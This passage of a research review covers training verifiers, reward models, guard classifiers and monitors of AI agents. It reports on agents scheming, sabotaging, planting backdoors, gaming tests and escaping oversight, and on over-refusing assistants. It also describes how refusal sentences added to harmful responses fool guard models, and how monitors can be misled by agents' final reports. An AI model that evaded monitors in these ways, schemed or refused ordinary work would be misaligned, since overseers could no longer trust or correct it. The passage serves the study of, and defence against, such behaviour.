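It makes sense that score accuracy did not change. If the verifier invented a serious problem in a perfect proof and marked the proof down, the original reward already penalized it for the wrong score. But the verifier could invent problems in a flawed proof and still be rewarded, because the low score happened to be right. Meta-verification therefore mainly makes the verifier's reasons more reliable, and we shouldn't assume that it also reduces the number of good proofs the verifier rejects.

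The same check can reduce false alarms when developers combine several analyses. Suppose a verifier has a 5% chance of inventing a serious problem in a correct proof. If it analyzed the proof 64 times and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 96%. Shao and colleagues needed many analyses to label difficult proofs, because a single analysis could miss a real error. If an analysis reported problems, they treated it as valid only if most of several meta-verifications confirmed them. They gave a proof a low score only if enough valid analyses agreed on that score. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

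In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in reward models that write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. A guess is right half the time, so rewarding only the choice can reinforce bad critiques. They added a reward for covering the points that a good critique should make, given only when the choice was right. With this reward, 17.1% of a 12-billion-parameter model's correct choices came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without it. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was also about 2 points higher.

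EnGRICH scores a critique's quality as 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m is the number of expected points the critique makes correctly, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it, which discourages careless claims. But the formula counts only the expected points, so adding an invented complaint about something else doesn't lower the score. To prevent over-flagging, a developer would also have to penalize such complaints.

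### Right verdicts with incoherent reasons

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give examples of rejections without a sensible reason. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B attempted hard math problems, and a verifier accepted each solution or rejected it with feedback for another attempt. The correct answer to one problem was 48, but the solver gave 54. An untrained verifier rejected the solution, then got 54 itself and concluded that the solver had been right. Judged only by its verdict, the verifier caught the error, but its feedback would lead the solver back to the same mistake. Wu and Raghunathan picked such cases as illustrations, so we don't know how common they are.

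Their remedy, self-trained verification, relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. They gave one copy of the verifier the reference solution and trained another copy, which did not see it, to match the first copy's verdicts and feedback. They also rewarded correct verdicts. Because the verifier learned from a copy of itself, the training needed neither human ratings nor a stronger model.

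On problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, the solver reached 27.4% accuracy after 20 rounds with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Self-trained verification also rewarded correct verdicts, so its larger gain shows that training on feedback helps, but not whether the verdict reward was necessary.

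Wu and Raghunathan also measured the value of feedback separately, by replacing all the verdicts with correct ones. Feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with telling the solver only that its solution appeared to be wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. So even the untrained verifier's comments were useful on average, despite the incoherent examples.

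Training did not remove all the incoherence. On a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier correctly rejected the solution, but it called the solver's figure of 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

Wu and Raghunathan also tried a reward based on meta-verification and saw little effect. This does not necessarily contradict Shao and colleagues' result. Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 instead of a specially trained meta-verifier, and they measured whether the solver's answers improved, whereas Shao and colleagues measured the quality of the verifier's analyses. A weak solver may not be able to use better analyses.

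Training Qwen3-8B only on the task objective, solving these problems, also made it slightly better at checking its own solutions than the original Qwen3-8B was at checking those same solutions. Self-trained verification improved the results much more, so training on the task alone was a poor substitute for training on criticism.

### What keeps a detection reward from causing false alarms

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts teaches it to judge both right and wrong work, which rewarding it based on revised answers failed to do. But if every correct verdict earns equal credit, as in Critique-RL, the reward favors rejecting any answer that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. This threshold may be unsuitable when false alarms and missed errors are not equally harmful.

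Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI weighed these costs for its code reviewer, the successor to CriticGPT. A comment is worth making only if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

where p is the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage from a false alarm. This means that the reviewer should comment only when p is above (V + F) / (S + F). If fixing a bug early saves an hour, and checking a comment and recovering from a false alarm cost 5 minutes each, the threshold is about 15%. For a minor problem that would cost only 6 minutes, it is about 91%.

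Developers can build a different threshold into the reward. If the critic loses a points for a false alarm and b points for a missed error, flagging gives the higher expected reward when the probability of an error is above a / (a + b). Making the penalty for a false alarm nine times the penalty for a missed error therefore sets the threshold at 90%. This works only if the critic's estimates of that probability remain accurate in use. A critic trained on MATH, where nearly two-thirds of the actor's answers were wrong, may greatly overestimate the chance of an error in work that is usually right. Its false alarms would then outnumber its correct flags, as in the earlier base-rate example.

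A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. Better information can reduce both. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

A second check for misbehavior should work best when the misbehavior leaves clear evidence. If a monitor reports that an agent edited the tests, another model can look for the edit in the transcript. A claim that the user had not allowed the edit is harder to check, because the second model has to interpret the same instructions and may misread them in the same way.

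## Experiments on reward models and content classifiers with several objectives

Reward models and content classifiers often have several objectives because people want several things from a response. For example, they want it to be useful but not to help someone rob a bank. In most of these experiments, the detection objective is to recognize harmful text, which is closer to misbehavior than a wrong answer is because it breaks a rule. But the overseer usually reads one request or response, not a record of what an agent did.

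The reward models learn mainly from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, if the responses have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable.

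### Help and harm in a single score

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, which the reward model learned to score lower. The researchers trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness.

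Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have been right about half the time, so this is clear negative transfer. If someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one, and a model trained only on helpfulness scores it higher. A model trained only on harmlessness can make the opposite mistake and, when the question is innocent, score an evasive answer above a helpful one.

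In the linear theory discussed earlier, opposite objectives can share features without loss if each has its own output head. Here both objectives shared a single score, so the model had to infer from the conversation which one applied. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed models may first classify the request and then score the response based on that classification. If so, training on both kinds of preference taught the models to detect harmful requests, even though the data had no labels marking which requests were harmful.

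Larger models did well on both kinds of comparison and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. This fits the prediction that interference is worse when capacity is limited. The conflict was specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues mixed in comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

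A good mixed reward model did not guarantee a well-balanced assistant. Early in the project, many assistants trained on these scores recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. An assistant could easily get a high harmlessness score by declining to answer, while being helpful took more skill. The model also learned from the harmlessness data what to avoid, but not how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. Training the assistant on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

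The reward models could score helpfulness and harm, but they were also poor at noticing well-written falsehoods. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model was right 86% of the time, but in its three most confident mistakes it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the preferred answer was presented as the result of a Google search and gave the wrong number of US presidential electors.

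Bai and colleagues also tested whether a detector could recognize harmful requests without training on any. They recorded a model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how far the activations on a new prompt were from the usual pattern. The best version separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.85. Adding just 10 harmful prompts as examples raised this to 0.94 in a large model. With the same 10 examples, the 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about as good as a model 4,000 times larger with no examples. So a detector can work fairly well without a detection objective, but a few examples can help more than a huge increase in size. Because this kind of detector responds to unusual prompts in general, it could also flag harmless ones.

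### Separate models for reward and cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, instead of combining the two into one score. They trained the two models on different labels for the same responses.

One reason was label quality. Crowdworkers who give a single overall preference must weigh harm against help, and different people weigh them differently. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% on overall preferences. When the researchers spot-checked the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and less than 80% of the overall ones.

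The other reason was to adjust the balance while training the assistant. Safe RLHF maximizes the helpfulness reward minus a multiple of the cost. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

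The cost model itself combines two objectives. It learns which of two responses is more harmful and also whether each response is harmful at all. For a pair with costs C_1 and C_2, where response 1 is the more harmful, the loss is

−log σ(C_1 − C_2) − log σ(s_1 C_1) − log σ(s_2 C_2)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change it. A model trained only to rank responses therefore has no natural threshold for flagging them. The other two terms supply one by pushing harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

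Ranking also helped, since the assistant's harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. This is evidence that two closely related detection objectives can complement each other, but they measured only the assistant's behavior and did not test whether ranking made the cost model's harm verdicts more accurate.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In a comparison using responses from the first round, training on overall preferences also made the assistant more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The comparison changed the labels, the number of reward models and the balancing method at once, and it did not include a single model with two heads trained on the separate labels. We can conclude that separate labels are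 useful, but not that the two objectives need separate models.

Later work keeps the distinction between help and harm but tries to strengthen the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained assistant is to satisfy the safety constraint. Safe RLHF also constrains only the average cost. If nine responses had a cost of −1 and one had a cost of 8, the average would be −0.1, which looks safe. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new algorithms, which don't need a fitted reward model, converge for conversations of varying length.

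### Several scores from shared layers

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a shared model on several objectives, which Safe RLHF did not do, though their objectives were aspects of quality instead of help and harm. One head learned from pairs of responses to give an overall score. The other learned to predict people's ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Both heads used the same internal features, and their losses had equal weight by default.

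The table shows how often a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model preferred the right response on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The model was trained on 40,000 pairs for the overall score and 20,000 responses with attribute ratings.

| Score used | Training | Difficult chat | Safety | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Pairs only | 37.5% | 66.2% | 64.2% |
| Overall | Both | 44.1% | 81.1% | 71.0% |
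| Attributes | Ratings only | 39.0% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Attributes | Both | 39.3% | 75.8% | 65.4% |

Joint training improved both scores, especially on safety. The average for the attribute score also rose in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 66.0% to 79.9%. But with 400,000 pairs and a larger set of ratings written by GPT models, joint training lowered the attribute score's accuracy on difficult chat from 50.0% to 48.3% in Gemma and from 65.1% to 61.0% in Mistral. In the table, joint training helped the Gemma model on difficult chat, but the model still did worse than guessing.

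The jointly trained model was also trained on more data than either single-objective model, which could explain part of its advantage. In a fairer comparison, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained separate models on the pairs and the ratings and combined their scores. They used ratings only for responses already in the pairs, so the second objective added labels but no new text. The jointly trained model gave better results than the two separate models when the researchers used the scores to choose responses or train on them. Sharing features therefore seems to have helped beyond what the extra labels added.

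The paper also offers a proof that joint training reduces the error of both heads. Each objective adds information about the shared weights, so the estimate of those weights varies less. But the proof assumes that one set of shared weights is right for both objectives and that attribute ratings agree with overall preferences on average. These assumptions are plausible for correctness and overall quality, but much less so for helpfulness and harmlessness on dangerous requests, where Bai and colleagues found that learning one preference alone reversed the other.

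The weights mattered even when the objectives were compatible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the attribute loss. At 0.01, the attribute score was slightly worse than after training on ratings alone, and at 10, the overall score was slightly worse than after training on pairs alone. Both scores improved at 0.1 and 1. Any negative transfer here was therefore weak in the sense defined earlier, because changing the weight removed it.

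Training in stages can leave the features learned in the first stage unchanged. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that first learns to rate several attributes of a response. A small gating layer then learns from pairs of responses how much each attribute should count, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The second stage can therefore weight the attributes badly, but it can't make the model worse at rating them.

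### Writing text as an auxiliary loss

An added objective can also help a reward model without teaching it anything new about what to judge. Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the head that writes text with a randomly initialized one that outputs a score. Early in training, errors from the random head can distort useful features the language model already had.

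Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping both heads. The resulting Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) learns to score responses with one head and to write text with the other, and both heads use the same features. The loss is

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

In the recommended version, L_reg falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response in each pair. The default α is 0.01, so this text-writing loss has about a hundredth the weight of the reward loss. It only helps to preserve features, and the score comes from the reward head, whereas generative verifiers write out their verdicts.

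The table compares GRM with an ordinary reward model, both based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The familiar test resembles the training data. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and neither model trained on it.

| Training pairs | Familiar data: ordinary | Familiar data: GRM | HHH-Alignment: ordinary | HHH-Alignment: GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% | 69.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
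| 40,000 | 68.8% | 71.5% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

The gain was much larger on unfamiliar data. On HHH-Alignment, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000. The results also support the idea that training distorts features. With 8,000 pairs, a model whose original features were frozen scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, higher than the ordinary model, whose features could change. With more data, the ordinary model overtook the frozen one.

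Yang and colleagues also replaced the preferred responses in the text-writing loss with general text from web pages, papers and books. This worked almost as well with 400,000 pairs, giving 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, but with 40,000 pairs it gave only half the usual gain, reaching 74.5%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from regularization, which any reasonable text can provide, and practice at writing good responses adds more when data is scarce.

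### What happens when another model optimizes the scores

A reward model can be accurate on fixed pairs and still have weaknesses that appear when another model searches for high-scoring responses. Yang and colleagues tested for this using a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on much more data, as a stand-in for human judgment. In one test, they generated up to 405 responses to each prompt, picked the one that the reward model under test scored highest, and scored it with the stand-in. When the models under test had 7 billion parameters, responses chosen using GRM improved on the starting point by 1.5 points on the stand-in's scale, compared with 0.5 points for those chosen using the ordinary reward model.

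The weaknesses were clearer in reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained a language model against ordinary reward models, its scores from those models kept rising, but its scores from the stand-in soon began to fall. Some of the resulting models ignored instructions or refused harmless requests. With GRM, both scores rose. GPT-4o compared responses to 100 prompts. With the smaller reward models, it preferred the model trained with GRM in 68% of cases and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 27%. With the larger reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%.

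Zhang, Liu and colleagues got less favorable results when they reran GRM. On prompts unlike its training data, choosing from more responses eventually lowered the stand-in's score, although reinforcement learning still raised it. On familiar prompts, reinforcement learning raised the stand-in's score quickly and then lowered it. With the model trained on both pairs and attribute ratings, the score kept rising in both settings. This suggests that a second objective about response quality protects a reward model better than one about writing text, but the quality objective requires ratings that GRM doesn't use.

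The two groups disagree about how carefully developers must choose the weight. Yang and colleagues found that values between 0 and 0.1 generally helped on unfamiliar data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 10 and reported that GRM was unstable and always worse than the ordinary model on RewardBench. Weights of 1 and 10 are far outside the range that Yang and colleagues recommend, but 0.01 is their default, and at that weight they had measured an improvement from 64.5% to 66.8% with the same amount of data. The disagreement may come from implementation details, so the default may not work in a new setup.

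None of these reward models outputs a warning when another model tries to exploit it. A more robust reward model gives bad responses lower scores, which removes some of the incentive for misbehavior, but a developer who wants to know when a model is exploiting the scores still needs a monitor.

### Joint training of a content classifier

Content classifiers, also called guard models, do give explicit verdicts. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge whether a user's request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Separating harm from refusal matters because a harmless response can still be wrong. If a user asks how to kill (stop) a Python process and an assistant refuses to discuss violence, a harm classifier won't flag the response.

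The researchers compared the joint model with three separate models, each trained to give one of the verdicts. The table shows F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Adversarial prompts disguise what the user wants.

| Verdict | Test | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Public tests | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Harmful request | WildGuardTest, adversarial | 85.5 | 84.2 |
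| Harmful request | WildGuardTest, all | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Harmful response | Public tests | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Harmful response | WildGuardTest, adversarial | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Harmful response | WildGuardTest, all | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusal | XSTest responses | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest, adversarial | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest, all | 88.6 | 87.3 |

The joint model did better on seven of the nine measures. Rao and colleagues mention one exception, refusals on XSTest, but their figures show that the joint model also did slightly worse on harmful requests across the full WildGuardTest. The XSTest gap is about two of the 449 responses, so neither exception is good evidence of interference.

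Most of the gains were small too. The one clear gain was 6 points for harmful responses on public tests, and extra data may explain it. More than half of the joint model's training examples were requests without responses, which a model trained only to judge responses presumably couldn't use. When Rao and colleagues removed about 9,500 requests written by human annotators from the joint model's training data, its score on those tests fell to 76.4, the same as the separate model's. Learning to recognize harmful requests probably helped the model recognize harmful responses. This positive transfer depends on the second objective bringing in relevant examples.

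### Refusal wording as a false sign of safety

A classifier can score well on average while relying on a shortcut that joint training might encourage. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in the WildGuard data, all labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on this data could therefore learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is safe, even if harmful instructions follow.

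To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to otherwise unchanged harmful responses. They tried three such sentences on nine guard models. For each guard, the table shows the share of harmful responses it originally caught and the share for which at least one of the sentences, placed at the beginning, changed its verdict to harmless.

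| Guard model | Training data | Also predicts refusals | Caught originally | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Refusals always labeled harmless | Yes | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Refusals almost always labeled harmless | Yes | 74.1% | 21.7% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | Undisclosed | No | 64.2% | 18.1% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Refusals almost always labeled harmless | Yes | 75.5% | 16.0% |
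| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | Yes | 76.6% | 8.9% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | Undisclosed | No | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | Yes | 81.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | More varied safe responses | No | 71.3% | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | More varied safe responses | No | 64.9% | 4.9% |

Adding refusal sentences to harmful responses made WildGuard miss more than half of those it had originally caught. Adding neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed its verdict in only 0.7% of cases, so a change in the text does not by itself explain the misses. Refusal wording also caused misses when placed in the middle or at the end of a response.

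These results show that the shortcut exists, but not that joint training causes it. Feng and colleagues did not compare a guard trained on both harm and refusals with one trained on harm alone. The three guards with known imbalances in their training data all predict refusals, while the two trained on more varied safe responses do not, so comparing these groups can't separate the effect of the data from that of the extra objective. LlamaGuard3 has no refusal verdict but still relies on the shortcut, and the larger Qwen3Guard has one but is fairly resistant. A refusal objective therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect, though undisclosed training makes these cases hard to interpret.

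Joint training could still make the shortcut worse. If training on a refusal objective makes the shared layers represent refusals clearly, the model can also use that feature for its harm verdict, as in Caruana's account of eavesdropping. Researchers could test this by adding refusal sentences to the inputs of models trained only to detect harmful responses, like the ones Rao and colleagues trained. If those models' verdicts changed as often as the joint model's, the label imbalance would be enough to explain the problem.

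Other results suggest that a guard can learn to recognize refusals without relying on the shortcut. Refusal sentences that changed WildGuard's harm verdict also made it call the response a refusal in only 61.6% of cases. Feng and colleagues found and disabled a small set of components involved in the shortcut. In WildGuard, this reduced the share of harmful responses whose verdict changed when a refusal sentence was added from 37.7% to 2.9%, while F1 for recognizing refusals rose from 88.5 to 90.2. This F1 score changed by no more than about 2 points in any of the five guards that give a refusal verdict.

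Developers could also address the cause by training on responses that refuse and then give harmful help anyway. The same precaution applies to overseers of agents. If all the honest runs in the training data end with a statement that the agent followed the rules, a monitor could learn to rely on the statement instead of checking the actions.

### Extending a classifier to new formats

A guard can also fail when a familiar kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format. A plan to leak private data might appear as a direct request or as one command in a long agent transcript. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a request, a response, a conversation, an agent transcript and a multi-agent transcript. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on three objectives.

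The main objective was to classify each example as safe or unsafe. One auxiliary loss brought the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats closer together and pushed those of different cases apart. A second discouraged overconfidence and underconfidence. For example, if the model was 95% confident about an agent transcript but gave the correct label an average probability of only 60% in the other formats, this loss lowered its confidence. By default, it penalized overconfidence more, because a person can review an uncertain case.

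On three tests with unfamiliar agent transcripts or safety policies, average F1 rose by 45.1 points over the original guard. On the original kinds of requests and responses, it fell by only 0.35 points. So adding objectives doesn't have to make a small classifier much worse at its original task. But the original guard had not trained on the new examples, so the 45-point gain reflects the combined effect of the data and all three objectives, not just the auxiliary losses.

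## Experiments on monitors trained to flag misbehavior by AI agents

Unlike most content classifiers, a monitor has to compare what an agent did with what the user asked for. Four studies from 2026 trained or tuned monitors to recognize sabotage, cheating or dishonesty, so they are the most direct evidence on detecting misbehavior. They mostly compare one kind of detection training with another, with general training, or with careful prompting. None trained a model to do the agents' work and then measured whether it became a better monitor.

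### What a monitor can learn from harmful requests

Martin and Roger fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 models to give one-token verdicts. They trained each copy on one kind of data: transcripts of agents, requests for help with cyberattacks, requests about chemical weapons, or movie reviews. They then tested the copies on agent transcripts from two settings that were not in the training data. Each copy had to detect whether the agent had pursued a side task, sabotaged the user's work or tried to escape oversight.

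Training on cyberattack requests alone gave 75% of the AUROC improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. The other two datasets helped less. The 75% may be an underestimate, because Martin and Roger chose the learning rate that worked best for training on agent transcripts, and they found that the best rate differs between datasets.

However, the two tasks overlap. The transcripts came from *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals that the user would not want. Typical side tasks were downloading and running a malicious script in one test setting, and adding an administrator backdoor to a cloud system in the other. A model trained to recognize cyberattacks would naturally flag these as suspicious. Storf and colleagues deliberately chose flagrant side tasks and left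 out milder misbehavior such as reward hacking, so we can't conclude that training on cyberattack requests would help a monitor detect that an agent had gamed its tests.

Qwen3-8B also kept getting better at monitoring agents as Martin and Roger added cyberattack requests to a fixed set of agent transcripts, even when there were 14 times as many requests as transcripts. Multi-task theory predicts this when one objective has little data and another shares its features. The result is encouraging for developers, who can generate harmful requests much more easily than realistic records of misbehavior.

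Martin and Roger also asked the trained models to summarize transcripts that contained a side task. Training on agent transcripts made the summaries more likely to mention the side task and to call it suspicious. Training on cyberattack requests made the summaries more likely to call the side task suspicious, but did not change how often they mentioned it. So training on the requests seems to have changed how the models judged the actions they noticed, but not how many they noticed.

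### From one-token verdicts to reasoning

A monitor can also reason about a transcript before giving a score, which usually works better than scoring it immediately. With reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.84. After one-token training on cyberattack requests, it reached 0.94, although the training data contained no reasoning.

Part of the gain came from detecting side tasks more consistently. Martin and Roger had the model judge each transcript eight times. The original model's responses mentioned a side task in only some attempts, while the trained model's responses mentioned it in nearly all of them. The trained model was also more likely to give a high suspicion score once it had detected a side task. Its scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold of 50 out of 100.

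Martin and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, the more obvious way to train a monitor that reasons, rewarding the model when its score was on the correct side of 50. This worked about as well as one-token training on the same transcripts, and one-token training followed by reinforcement learning worked best. They had not tuned the reinforcement learning carefully, so the comparison doesn't show that one-token training, which takes less compute, can replace it. The benefit of one-token training may also depend on the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons before it answers, it had only small and inconsistent effects on verdicts with reasoning.

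The link between the two formats can reduce the need for labels. In another experiment, the model judged unlabeled transcripts with reasoning, then trained on its own verdicts in the one-token format. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. But the transcripts came from a collection in which half the runs contained misbehavior. If only one in a thousand did, most of the model's "bad" labels could be false alarms, and training on them might teach it to flag too often.

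### When a trained monitor ignores its prompt

Detection training on a single task also caused two failures. In the first, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", a model trained to answer whether a request was a cyberattack began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation under the same narrow prompt. In the second, which they call "sticking", a model trained on harmful requests was asked a new question about similar requests, "is the user French?". It kept answering "yes" for cyberattacks, although it had answered the question correctly before training.

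Both failures make sense given the training data. Every example came with the same question, so the model could reduce its loss without using the question. There were also no chemical-weapons requests with the answer "no", so the rule "flag anything harmful" fitted the data as well as the rule "flag cyberattacks".

The model did not keep following its training on cyberattack requests when it moved to agent transcripts, probably because the two look so different. Sticking to training is a greater risk when a developer revises the instructions of a monitor already in use. If the new prompt allows an action that the old one prohibited, a monitor that sticks to its training would keep flagging it.

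Standard benchmarks may not reveal sticking. After training on 42,000 cyberattack examples, Qwen3-8B's score went from 0.854 to 0.856 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 0.595 to 0.596 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This is good evidence that the detection objective did not damage general ability. But sticking appeared when new instructions were paired with the requests used in training, and IFEval doesn't test that combination.

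Training the detector on general instructions after the detection training largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original detection task. This second objective made the detector better at following its prompt, even though it taught the model nothing about misbehavior.

The source of the instruction data may partly explain this result. Martin and Roger replaced the responses in a public dataset with responses written by the Qwen3 model they were training. If a model trains on ordinary samples of its own writing, the average gradient is zero at first, because its probabilities already match the data. Once detection training changes the model, the same data pulls it back toward its earlier behavior. That would make it use the prompt again, but could also undo some of the detection training. Responses from another model might have had different effects.

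### How general training dilutes the detection signal

Developers will often want one model that can both monitor agents and do other work. Martin and Roger's mixture, described earlier, had only 3,000 scored tokens from agent transcripts, compared with about 800 million from general instruction data.

In a batch of 64 detection examples, each verdict has 1/64 of the weight. A batch of the same size from the shuffled mixture typically contains about one verdict and 63 instruction responses of 4,000 tokens each, so the verdict has about 1/252,000 of the weight, or roughly 4,000 times less. Detection training can therefore have little effect even if the gradients of the two objectives don't conflict.

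The experiment compared the shuffled mixture with detection training alone and with detection training followed by instruction training, in models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Shuffling lost much of the benefit at every size. Training on detection first worked about as well as detection training alone, even though the model then trained on 800 million tokens of other data.

However, the benefit lasted much better in the 235-billion-parameter model than in the smallest model. The researchers lacked the resources to test the other remedy, a larger weight on the detection loss, in the largest model, so we don't know whether large models need staged training or just a suitable weight.

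Researchers who report interference should at least state how many scored tokens each objective contributes, and try weights that make up for the imbalance.

### How much fine-tuning adds to a good prompt

Martin and Roger measured improvement over one prompted model, but developers can also improve a monitor by finding a better prompt. Storf and colleagues tested how much a better prompt can help. Their monitors read the agent's actions and outputs but not its private reasoning. The monitors reasoned about the transcript before giving a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

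The researchers chose prompts using 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of which contained scheming. Some transcripts were episodes invented entirely by one model, while others had one model play the agent and another simulate its software environment. The final test used 7,500 runs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in real software environments, where programs checked whether the agent had completed a harmful side task. The researchers measured average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, so guessing would score 0.1 and a perfect monitor 1.

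Trying 15 prompts on each of three leading models was enough to reach a score of 0.853 or 0.866, depending on which synthetic transcripts were used to choose among them. Refining the prompts further, by hand or with optimization programs, mostly failed to improve the monitors or made them worse, though one set of hand-refined prompts did better. Otherwise, refinement tended to fit the prompts to quirks of the synthetic transcripts. After three rounds of manual changes, correcting some errors introduced others.

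Storf and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning in one model, Kimi K2.6. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised its score by 0.19 over the starting prompt. Fine-tuning on the 2,000 synthetic transcripts gave no significant further improvement.

This result looks inconsistent with Martin and Roger's large gains from fine-tuning, but the experiments differed in several ways. Kimi K2.6 is far larger than Qwen3-8B and may already have had most of the skills that the smaller model learned. Kimi K2.6 also trained on synthetic transcripts, while Martin and Roger's monitors trained on runs in real environments similar to those in the test. A careless starting prompt is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-8B's gains, because Martin and Roger's prompt already listed specific warning signs, such as final reports that omit some of the agent's actions.

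Better data alone may not improve prompted monitors much further. Storf and colleagues chose and refined a prompt using 1,000 transcripts from the same environments as the test, and it scored 0.81, no better than prompts chosen with synthetic data. They tried only one round of refinement, and their fine-tuning experiment covered one model and one training configuration. It seems safest to compare a trained monitor with the best of several prompts, since choosing among prompts can account for a large share of the possible gain.

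### Labeling the attempt or its success

Detection training also depends on what counts as a bad run. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, but another test still fails. A developer could label the run as bad because the agent tried to cheat, or as harmless because the cheating didn't work.

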